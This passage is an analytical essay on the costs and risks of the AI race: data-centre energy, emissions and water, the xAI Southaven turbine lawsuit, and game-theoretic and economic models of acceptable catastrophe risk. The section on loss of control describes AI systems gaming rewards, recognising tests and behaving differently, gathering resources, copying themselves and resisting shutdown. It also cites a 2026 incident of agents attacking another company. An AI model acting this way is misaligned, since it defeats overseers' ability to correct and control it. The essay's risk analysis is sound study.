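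The IEA expects data centres to use about 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, or 3% of world demand. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 gives a slightly higher figure, 1,000 TWh, with AI responsible for about three-quarters of the increase, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Forecasts beyond 2030 diverge more. A high scenario in PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030* has data centres using 4.4% of the world's electricity by 2035. In the near term, shortages of memory chips, chip packaging and power equipment make very fast growth unlikely.

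Ordinary chatbot use explains little of this. The energy an AI system needs for a given task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If people replaced every conventional web search with a simple chatbot question, this would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use today. But agents, video generation and long chains of reasoning can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request, and the labs are now competing to sell agents. Jevons' paradox, which reassures the White House economists about jobs, is bad news for energy use because each gain in efficiency makes heavier uses affordable.

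Emissions depend on where the electricity comes from. Biswas's *US, China lead AI expansion* reports that by 2030 the IEA expects gas to supply about 60% of the power for AI data centres in the United States and coal to supply about half in China. In the European Union, renewables should provide nearly 70% of the power for data centres. Companies' claims can make their power look greener than it is. Renewables make up almost half of the power that data centres contract to buy, but coal and gas generate close to 60% of what they use, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The article also reports that the IEA expects data centres' emissions from coal and gas to rise by 70% by 2030.

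The IEA earlier estimated that emissions would double to about 350 million tonnes in 2035. That implies roughly 175 million tonnes now and, with a 70% rise, 300 million in 2030. Even the 2035 figure would be about 2% of emissions from the world's power stations and under 1% of the roughly 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted each year from the world's energy use.

Water is more of a local problem. Many data centres cool their servers by evaporating water, and many of the power stations that supply them use water too. In 2025 the IEA estimated that data centres consumed about 560 billion litres a year, including water used to generate their electricity, and that this could rise to about 1,200 billion by 2030. Even the higher figure is well under a thousandth of the water that people take from rivers, lakes and aquifers, but data centres' water use matters a great deal to a town with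 a dry summer and several of them. Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that in February 2026 communities in Johor, a Malaysian state that has become a hub for data centres, protested about the centres' water use.

### How the race adds emissions

The IEA's figures don't separate the electricity used to answer customers' requests from the electricity companies use to compete with one another. Some of the latter goes to duplicated work. Each lab trains its own models on much the same public text, then replaces them within months because a rival has released something better. Answering customers' questions involves much less waste, since a person who asks Claude something usually doesn't also ask ChatGPT.

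Companies also build data centres ahead of demand, which could raise emissions even if the demand never comes, according to *Estimating the growth in emissions from AI data centres* (Vanderbauwhede, 2026). Vanderbauwhede is a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow and a sharp critic of the industry. Data-centre companies have to start building years before they have customers, so electricity generators plan for the load in advance. They keep old coal and gas plants open and build new ones instead of switching to cheaper renewables. Once a plant exists, its owner wants to sell everything it can produce. Chip makers have the same incentive. Vanderbauwhede also finds that making servers and building data centres adds considerably to total emissions.

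Vanderbauwhede blames hype more than rivalry, but fear of falling behind is one reason companies build so early. Some evidence fits his account. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA says planned data centres in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support. The IEA also expects that companies won't build all of them. Emissions from the boom would then be lower than the announcements suggest, but the surplus that worries him would be more likely.

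The clearest case of haste is in Southaven, Mississippi. Connecting a large site to the grid can take years, so xAI, now owned by Musk's rocket company SpaceX, used gas turbines on trailers there to power Colossus 2, its data centre just over the state line in Memphis. In April 2026 the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, sued xAI for running a power plant without the air permits that the Clean Air Act requires. According to the complaint, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026), the plant has at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts.

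An average American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, or 1.2 kilowatts on average, so at full power the turbines could supply about 410,000 households. They would rarely all run at full power, because a site with its own gas plant needs spare machines. The IEA estimates that such sites must build 30% to 70% more capacity than they need. Without that spare capacity, the turbines could supply about 240,000 to 320,000 households, compared with about 250,000 in the city of Memphis.

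xAI argued that the turbines were mobile and so needed no permit, and Mississippi's regulators agreed. In June 2026 the US Justice Department asked the court to throw out the case. It described the turbines as a matter of national security and the suit as "overly burdensome regulation", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. This is the argument for winning the race, used in court against a pollution law. Judge Debra Brown rejected the government's request and then, on 30 October, xAI's own. She hasn't yet decided whether the company broke the law, and Arnold & Porter's *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026) expects appeals on both questions.

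Meanwhile xAI kept adding turbines. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* (2026) reports that xAI installed 59 in July, and that in August it promised to replace the unpermitted ones with a permitted plant, which would take at least a year. By not waiting for that plant, xAI probably gained about a year. A company with no rivals could have waited. The NAACP says the site could emit more than 5,000 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, which cause smog and irritate the lungs, but the court hasn't tested this estimate.

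Racing probably increased smog more than carbon dioxide emissions. The data centre would have run largely on gas anyway, though small turbines usually burn more gas per unit of electricity than large power stations. Permits mainly limit pollutants that harm people living nearby. Other companies are copying the approach, although Southaven may be unusual. The IEA expects data centres to have between 15 and 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States.

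### Could AI save more energy than it uses?

AI can also reduce emissions, for instance by running factories more efficiently, spotting faults in power grids and helping existing lines carry more electricity. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses could save more than 13 exajoules (roughly 3,600 TWh) of energy a year by 2035. That is about 3% of the energy the world's consumers use, and nearly four times the electricity data centres are expected to need in 2030.

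This is a serious argument, but the savings depend on energy companies and factories adopting AI, and the IEA says they aren't yet taking full advantage of it. In its survey of energy companies, the largest obstacle was a lack of digital skills. The IEA calculates that economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which might cancel all of the savings.

The savings don't justify racing either, because a grid operator can look for faults with a year-old model and gains only lower prices from the labs' rivalry. The better defence of racing on climate grounds is that data centres are a small part of the problem. The IEA finds that energy policies and technologies will affect energy demand far more than any economic boost from AI will, so a government that cared mainly about the climate would not start with data centres.

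### What later laws can repair

Higher electricity bills would be among the easier harms to fix. The IEA doesn't yet see a clear link between data centres and electricity prices, and regulators can make the companies pay for the power lines they need. Regulators can also shut down dirty turbines and limit water use, although closing a turbine won't cure asthma that people already have.

Inequality is harder to address. A government can tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, for example as a basic income, which Amodei says may be necessary if the demand for labour falls for good. But it can do this easily only if the companies are within its jurisdiction. If a model made in San Francisco replaces call-centre workers in Manila, most of the profit arises in America and most of the unemployment in the Philippines. Payments also can't fully make up for a career that never started. Economists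 have found that people who graduate into a recession often earn less for ten years or more.

Data centres add a small amount of carbon dioxide to the air, but the addition is close to permanent, because carbon dioxide stays there for centuries and a gas plant built in a hurry can run for thirty years.

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate how likely 24 AI risks were to cause a catastrophe within five years (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts gave competition among developers and states a 16.6% chance of doing so if governments and companies carried on as usual. With practical precautions, that fell to 10% or below, while concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental harm all stayed above 10%. However, $100 billion of damage was enough to count as a catastrophe. By the estimates above, data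 centres will emit about 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in those five years, which alone would cause more than $200 billion of harm at the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of $190 a tonne. The percentages are also opinions, and the experts may have had different disasters in mind. Even so, they thought precautions would do more about the race than about some of its likely results.

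Concentrated power is the hardest of these harms to reverse, because people need political power to repair the others. Voters can raise taxes on AI companies in 2035 only if those companies still obey the legislature and the legislature still needs voters. Safeguards such as court control over autonomous weapons must therefore be in place before the weapons are. Governments in a race have a reason to delay these safeguards, since each will worry that its rival's weapons won't need a court's approval.

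## How much risk of catastrophe is the lead worth?

People who lose their jobs or breathe dirtier air because of AI can still vote and sue, but nobody could repair a catastrophe that killed everyone or left people permanently unable to control the systems they had built. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that racing could end in defeat, war or loss of control over AI. Defeat would hurt only the loser, but war or loss of control could ruin the winner too.

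### From haste to loss of control

Developers can't specify exactly what they want from an AI system, so in training they reward it for something measurable, such as passing a set of tests. Capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. The reward also depends on what a system does, not why it does it, so a model with honest habits could get the same score as one that has merely learned to recognise tests. Frontier models can now often recognise tests, and they sometimes behave differently as a result.

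Telling the two models apart takes time, which a lab in a race doesn't have. Suppose the lab releases the system anyway, with access to the internet and the lab's research code. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power and no interruptions. A system whose goal differs slightly from the intended one may therefore gather resources and resist shutdown, perhaps by copying itself to other machines or persuading people to leave it running. While its overseers are more capable than it is, they can notice this and retrain it. If it helps to build much more capable successors before anyone notices, they may not get another chance to correct the mistake. The system needn't be hostile to do harm, and Stephen Hawking compared humanity's position to that of ants whose anthill is on the site of a planned hydroelectric dam.

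Racing leaves less time for safety work, draws staff and computing power away from it, and encourages labs to keep secrets from outsiders who might spot a problem. Developers will also disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious one can decide for everyone by going ahead.

There is evidence for the early steps. Rendall and colleagues cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company as a case of AI systems knowingly breaking rules in pursuit of reward. Nobody has observed the later steps, and Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that each must be justified separately. For extinction to occur, a failure would have to spread, attempts to stop it would have to fail, and survivors around the world would have to be unable to recover. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, as a separate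 outcome. Loss of control would lead to disempowerment more directly than to extinction.

### From fear of defeat to war

A war could start without any AI system misbehaving. Suppose American labs seem close to superintelligence, and Chinese leaders believe it would let the United States find their submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down every missile they fired. Their nuclear weapons would then no longer deter an attack. If they expect to be defenceless in a year, they may prefer to act now, first with cyberattacks on the labs and, if those fail, with strikes on data centres. The United States would probably retaliate, and the conflict could become nuclear.

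AI makes such a crisis harder to manage because satellites can photograph missile silos but can't measure how capable a model is. Both sides have to guess, and both may conclude that they would win. Faster military AI would also leave leaders less time to decide, and a weaker state might be tempted to automate the launch of its nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. The two powers might already fight over Taiwan, whose status Beijing disputes, and an AI race adds to the tension because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

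Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that either country would attack. Many policymakers regard superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy a rival's programme, and a government seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over what looks like ordinary business. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. But a state will act on what it believes, and in the Cuban missile crisis the United States risked nuclear war over a change in the balance of power.

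Reducing the risk of an attack by a rival can increase the risk from unsafe AI, and vice versa. Officials who dismiss superintelligence won't bomb data centres over it, but they won't insist on safety work either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a long lead would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and get safety right. But a long lead also gives a rival more to fear, and Rendall and colleagues object that his plan seems to assume that China wouldn't attack before the United States had finished.

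### How much the risk estimates can tell us

Published estimates of the danger vary widely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* cites a 2022 survey of AI experts whose median estimate of an existential disaster was 10%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, led by Katja Grace, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give a probability.

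None of these figures is based on past cases, because nobody has built a superintelligence. The people surveyed know how to build AI, but that doesn't make them good forecasters. Grace's respondents gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but many researchers now expect this within a decade. Both surveys also predate the acceleration and accidents of 2026. "Existential disaster" can cover disempowerment as well as death, so two people who both answer 10% may mean different things. The figures also cover all the risk from AI, including risk that would exist without the haste of a race. It seems reasonable to treat anything from 1% to several tens of per cent as possible and to ask what risk would be worth taking.

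### One planner for everyone

Economists have approached this question by imagining a single decision-maker who acts for everyone. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Jones (2023), starts from the value people put on their own lives. A typical American estimate for a 40-year-old with 40 years left is about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six times what a person consumes in it.

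In his first example, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. People value a year of life at six times their consumption, so the risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The gain is larger, so the planner goes ahead. At a 2% risk, the loss would be 12% and the planner would never start. The multiple rises as people get richer, and at a 1% risk the planner stops when it reaches ten.

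How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with γ, the curvature of the utility function, which converts consumption into wellbeing. At γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling. If γ = 1, Jones's planner uses the AI for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is one in three. If γ = 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and an accumulated risk of 4%.

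A one-off gamble makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose AI will either raise everyone's consumption tenfold at once or kill everyone. Let today's consumption be 1 and let death have a utility of 0. Jones's formulas for the utility of consumption c are then:

u(c) = A + log c, if γ = 1

u(c) = A − c^(1−γ) / (γ − 1), if γ is greater than 1

The constant A makes today's utility, u(1), equal to 6, which matches the value of a year of life. The planner accepts a risk x if (1 − x) × u(10) exceeds u(1), so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 6/u(10).

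| Curvature | A | Utility at ten times today's consumption | Highest acceptable risk | With unlimited consumption | With tenfold consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 6 | 8.30 | 28% | just under 100% | 46% |
| γ = 2 | 7 | 6.90 | 13% | 14% | 35% |
| γ = 3 | 6.5 | 6.495 | 8% | 8% | 31% |

Curvature matters because it determines how much more wealth could improve life. At γ = 2, the average American already has six-sevenths of the highest utility that money can provide, and at γ = 3 about 92% of it. People should not accept a chance of death larger than the remaining share, however rich AI would make them. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1) there is no ceiling, so any chance of survival, however small, would justify a gamble on unlimited wealth. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, and much of the economic literature assumes a curvature above 1.

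In his fuller model, which spreads growth over time, the limits are even lower (4.9% for γ = 2 and 1.9% for γ = 3) because people would have become richer without AI and AI's benefits take years to arrive.

These numbers describe Americans. Jones notes that poor people have more to gain and should be more willing to gamble. But at γ = 2, the formula gives a negative utility to anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, which implies they would be better off dead. A planner for the whole world would need a different formula.

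Longer lives change the answer far more than extra money does. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way a tenth car does, and they are in the same units as the years that extinction would take away. When Jones assumes that AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the limit in his fuller model rises from 4.9% to 29% at γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at γ = 3. The last column of the table applies the same change, and his discount rate of 1% a year, to the tenfold gamble. Curvature matters much less with longer lives because most of the gain no longer comes from consumption.

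If AI only makes people richer, Jones's limit on acceptable risk falls towards zero as the planner cares more about future generations. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit can rise above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. That result assumes a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of humanity. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree, and they have a good reason, since the survivors of the smaller disaster could rebuild.

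### Waiting to learn more

In Jones's model, waiting can't make AI safer, though he grants that in reality it might. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and find that it should adopt the technology slowly at first and then faster.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose a technology has a four-in-five chance of being safe and worth 10, and a one-in-five chance of doing irreversible harm of 30. Adopting it at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2. If people wait a year, find out whether it is safe, and adopt it only if it is, they lose a year's benefits, say 1, but avoid the harm. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 9, or 7.2. If they could undo most of the harm, reducing it to 3, adopting at once would be worth 7.4, slightly better than waiting.

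The published version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), shows that, counterintuitively, faster growth in a technology's productivity is a reason to adopt it more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to that productivity. A more powerful system is then also more dangerous, so people have more to lose by using it before they understand it.

The argument for waiting is weaker if people can learn about harms only by using the technology. Caution can also slow useful work. Gans (2024) cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting of implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. But while people can study and correct small failures, they can't learn from one that causes their extinction.

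### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing, so never building it would be deadly too. Bostrom compares building it to a risky operation on a heart patient rather than to Russian roulette.

His simplest calculation assumes the average person has 40 years left. If a successful launch of superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching immediately, with a chance x of killing everyone, raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The calculation compares launching now with never launching, so it leaves out the option of making the system safer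 first.

Bostrom's later models include the option of delaying launch while safety work continues. If launching today carried a 20% risk and safety work cut that risk by a tenth each year, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* puts the best wait at about eight months. With a 50% starting risk, it would be 9.4 years. If safety work instead halved the risk each year, the best wait would be 2.6 years for a 20% starting risk and 3.9 years for a 50% one. Discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens the eight-month wait to 2.6 years.

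These figures probably understate how long it is worth waiting. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, Bostrom assumes that everyone has the same one-in-40 chance of dying each year before the launch. Among 8.3 billion people, that would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. The real death rate is about 0.75% a year because most people alive today are fairly young, and at that rate the eight-month wait would become several years.

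Another problem is that Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* takes a person-affecting view, which considers only the interests of people who already exist. Critics on the LessWrong forum objected that existing people also want humanity to outlast them. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought its implications worth working out. He also agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom regards the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

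Bostrom's practical advice is more cautious than the 97% suggests. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause before full deployment, because researchers learn most about a system's safety once they have built it. He assumes that safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next twelve, and more slowly after that. His results often favor pauses of about 16 months. A lab whose rivals are a few months behind couldn't pause that long without losing its lead. He also warns that a badly planned pause could do more harm than good, for example by moving the work to less scrupulous developers.

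### Why a racer would accept more risk

Jones's formula gives the same limit on risk for a thousand people as for eight billion. If everyone shared equally in the gains and the danger, a selfish person would choose the same limit as Jones's planner, but in a race the gains and the danger fall on different people.

Suppose only the leading country gets richer from the tenfold gamble, with γ = 2. It has 4% of the world's population, as the United States does, and everyone else lives as before unless the catastrophe happens. The leading country's citizens would accept a risk of up to 13%. A planner who counted everyone equally would accept about 0.6%, because 96% of the people in danger would get nothing in return.

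A racer should accept more risk when some of its gains come at its rivals' expense. Suppose two equally large countries are competing, and losing would cut a country's consumption by a third, reducing its utility to 5.5. A country that would otherwise lose should accept up to a 20% risk of catastrophe to win. The planner would accept no extra risk to change the winner, since the two countries would merely swap places.

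*Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a student paper still in draft, adds two competing teams to Jones's model with logarithmic utility. The planner keeps using AI until the chance of survival falls to 67%. When the gap between the teams is narrow, the leader continues until it falls to 25%, because it has to go far enough that the follower no longer finds overtaking worth the extra risk. The survivors would be about a million times richer, but even the winner's expected utility is 4.9, compared with 6 if nobody had used the AI. If the gap were twice as wide, the leader could stop where the planner would without being overtaken.

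By the same arithmetic, the billionaires who run the labs should be among the most cautious people, since more money can hardly improve their lives. At γ = 2, someone who consumes a hundred times the American average should accept at most about a 0.14% risk in exchange for unlimited wealth. If the billionaires accept more, they must want something else, such as influence, a place in history or a much longer life. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should take riskier gambles than humanity as a whole.

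Or they may think the danger will exist whatever they do. If a lab expects a rival to launch a system with a 13% risk of killing everyone, launching an equally risky one first adds no danger and wins the lab the prize.

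## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

If a rival will build a dangerous system anyway, holding back alone achieves little, so the obvious remedy is an agreement that binds both sides. People who think racing is unavoidable reply that each side would break it. Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *The Free World Must Prevail* calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful", since "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". He contrasts such a treaty with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, which left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so neither could have overwhelmed the other by cheating and building more. An agreement to have no superintelligence would be more like an agreement to have no warheads, where a side that cheated successfully would have a monopoly.

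### Two games

This argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game that the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both kept quiet than if both talked.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the LessWrong forum by a philosophy teacher, argues that AI is more like a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, but either can catch a rabbit alone. The post uses the nuclear build-up as its example of a prisoner's dilemma. An arsenal costs 1, and a country that has the only one can take 2 from its rival. Its example of a stag hunt is the nuclear stand-off, in which both countries can retaliate if attacked, but striking first weakens the other's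 reply.

| What the two sides do | Your payoff in the build-up (prisoner's dilemma) | Your payoff in the stand-off (stag hunt) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build or strike | 1 | −2 |
| Both build or strike | −1 | −4 |
| Only the other side builds or strikes | −2 | −5 |

In the build-up, building leaves you better off whether your rival holds back (1 instead of 0) or builds too (−1 instead of −2). Your rival reasons the same way, so you both end up with −1. In the stand-off, you do best to hold fire if you expect the other side to, and to strike if you expect an attack, so peace and war are both equilibria. An agreement to keep the peace needs no penalties, because neither side gains by breaking it as long as it trusts the other to comply.

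### Adding the risk of catastrophe

The post then models the race to superintelligence. If neither side builds it, both get 0. The first side to build it loses control of its system with probability p, a catastrophe in which both sides get −d. Otherwise, the first builder gains W and the other side loses W. If both build, each has an even chance of being first.

Suppose your rival holds back. You get 0 if you hold back too, and if you build you can expect

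(1 − p) × W − p × d

Building is worth less than 0, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium, when

p > W / (W + d)

The threshold is 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (d = 9W), and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety whom the post quotes, claimed that restraint makes sense only if the risk is "well north of 50%". That would be roughly right if a catastrophe were no worse than winning is good.

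The table sets W at 10 and d at 90.

| What the two sides do | Your payoff if p = 5% | Your payoff if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | 5 | −10 |
| Both build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Only the other side builds | −14 | −26 |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the risk is 5% and a stag hunt if it is 20%. Ash objected that AI is unlike nuclear weapons because a country that has held back from building it can't retaliate against one that has built it. He is right about that, but restraint at 20% doesn't depend on retaliation, because a country that broke the agreement would endanger itself.

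The threshold equals Jones's limit on acceptable risk, with W as the gain in utility and d as the loss from extinction. At a curvature of 2, that limit was 13% for a tenfold rise in consumption and 35% if AI also halved the death rate. A government that put the risk at 20% would therefore keep to an agreement if it expected AI only to make its citizens richer, but would want to break it if it also expected them to live much longer.

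### Where the fear of losing comes in

The threshold doesn't depend on the harm from losing, L, which can differ from W. If your rival is holding back, you can't lose the race, so even a very large L gives you no reason to break an agreement to hold back.

It matters a great deal when you aren't sure that the other side will keep the agreement. Let q be the probability that it holds back. If it does, building makes you worse off by p × d − (1 − p) × W. If it doesn't, building makes you better off by (1 − p) × (W + L) / 2, because you get an even chance of winning instead of certain defeat. You should hold back only if

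q × [p × d − (1 − p) × W] ≥ (1 − q) × (1 − p) × (W + L) / 2

With W = 10, d = 90 and p = 20%, the term in square brackets is 18 − 8 = 10. The gain from building when your rival also builds is 4 if the harm from losing the race is 0, 8 if it is W, and 16 if it is 3W. The trust you need is then 4/14, 8/18 or 16/26, as the middle row shows.

| Risk of catastrophe | Trust needed if losing costs 0 | If losing costs W | If losing costs 3W |
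|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 69% | 81% | 90% |
| 20% | 29% | 44% | 62% |
| 50% | 6% | 11% | 20% |

Warnings that the loser of the race will be ruined can make an agreement harder to reach, even though they are irrelevant to whether both sides would gain by keeping it.

The top row is a problem for the post's conclusion that cooperation with China should be possible "by lab CEOs' own lights". The post's evidence is that Amodei and Musk have put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls it "definitely non-zero". At 10%, if a catastrophe is 9 times as bad as winning is good (d = 9W), restraint requires complete certainty that the other side will also hold back. If it is 99 times as bad, which the post treats as plausible, 9% confidence is enough. So the conclusion depends heavily on how bad people think extinction or permanent loss of control would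 be compared with coming second.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that Beijing favours arms control on AI partly because it intends to cheat. In the model, someone who gives China a 10% chance of complying should race at a 20% risk, however bad losing would be. That position is coherent even if the race is a stag hunt, so showing that it is one won't persuade a sceptic without some means of checking compliance.

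### Slowing down is different from stopping

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a different result about the fear of losing. They assume that one of two countries will certainly develop AGI. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls below 0.5, to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger.

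When your rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises your chance of being first by 0.5 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

If c is larger than that, the race becomes a stag hunt, a type of coordination game. A worse defeat widens the gap between winning and losing, which makes rushing more valuable, as it did for the lab tempted to skip a safety test. A danger that once held both countries back may then no longer be enough.

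The two models reach different conclusions because they define restraint differently. In the post, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, so nobody loses. In RAND's model, it means that both countries keep going at a safer pace, and one of them still comes second. RAND's model fits Amodei's pacing proposal better, since he proposes a slower race, while the post's model fits a permanent ban. If both sides expected a ban to end in ten years, they would compete to be well placed when it ended, and the harm from losing would matter again.

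*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two states that may start from unequal positions. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that pauses creates no risk itself and may still build advanced AI first, though its chances are lower. In the harshest version, a safe win is worth 1 and losing to a safe rival is worth 0. If the two states are level and capability largely decides the outcome, a mutual pause is stable by the paper's formulas when a catastrophe would mean a loss of at least 1.6. Above 8.9, each state would pause even if the other raced. Between those values, each would pause only if it expected the other to do the same, which makes the game a stag hunt. If the loser could count on 30% of the winner's payoff, the lower threshold would fall from 1.6 to 0.8.

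Suppose one state has a lead that would give it an 88% chance of winning if both chose the same policy, and that a catastrophe would bring a loss of 2. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway and gains little by taking risks. The laggard races, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion. It is neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt, and greater trust wouldn't help, since the laggard races even when it is certain that the leader has paused. The laggard would pause too if the loser's expected payoff were raised to 40% of the winner's.

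RAND's second paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), is more pessimistic. It models the United States and China as players who can cooperate or sabotage each other. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding destabilising new weapons, pre-emptive strikes or repeated rounds makes matters worse, although repetition often helps rivals cooperate. Cooperation may become possible only when the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

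This agrees with the other models on one point, that players who don't fear a shared catastrophe will race. Aschenbrenner doubts that fear would be enough to restrain them, because governments that understood AI well enough to worry about its safety would also understand what they could win. In the post's terms, p and W would rise together, and whether restraint became easier would depend on which rose faster.

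### When both sides would rather race

Both countries may prefer a race to a world without superintelligence, in which case there is no dilemma. The post calls this deadlock and notes that it can arise when the risk is low and the gain from winning exceeds the harm from losing. If losing does no harm, a race in which both build is worth (1 − p) × W / 2 − p × d to each side. This is positive when p is below W / (W + 2d), which is about 5% if d = 9W. People who think the danger is small and expect even the losers to get cheap medicine and abundant energy would refuse a ban even if they trusted the other side completely.

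They might still want a slower race. With W = 10, d = 90, no penalty for losing and a 4% risk, a race is worth 1.2 to each side. If a two-year delay cut the risk to 2%, the race would be worth 3.1. Waiting would be better unless the benefits lost over those two years were worth more than 1.9, about a fifth of the value of winning.

### When the two sides disagree about the danger

The post and the RAND report assume that both sides see the same risk. Suppose instead that one government puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%. The first will build whatever the other does. The second would prefer mutual restraint but knows the first won't hold back, so it builds too.

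The same thing can happen to two governments that are equally frightened. Suppose both put the risk at 20%, but each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other puts it at 5%. Each then expects the other to hold back at most 40% of the time. If losing the race means a loss of W, holding back is worthwhile only if the other is at least 44% likely to do the same. Both therefore build, though they would have kept an agreement if each had known what the other believed.

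Rivals may also regard each other as reckless. If you think your own system would carry a 20% risk and your rival's 40%, racing looks partly like a safety measure, because you might build yours first. To hold back, you would need to be 62% confident that your rival will too, up from 44%. Both sides can believe this about each other at once, and the reasoning is close to the argument that careful labs must stay ahead of careless ones.

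Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see the danger. They cite a 2023 poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future, and the Bletchley Declaration of the same year, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their evidence is also more about the public and about governments in 2023 than about the people who would negotiate an agreement now. Rendall and colleagues note that President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Xi Jinping mentioned the risk of losing control in a recent speech, according to the post, but a government that planned to cheat would also have reason to sound worried.

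### What the first builder wins

The post also assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent any later one. Under this assumption, winning is valuable and only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. Both also worked on the paper by Rendall and colleagues, and Dung on the one by Roussel and colleagues, so the three papers are not independent.

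If they are right, restraint becomes easier. Halving W from 10 to 5 while d stays at 90 lowers the threshold from 10% to about 5%. A milder defeat also lowers the trust each side needs. Abraham and colleagues add that a country might do better by coming second and benefiting from the leader's efforts, in which case accelerating would gain it nothing.

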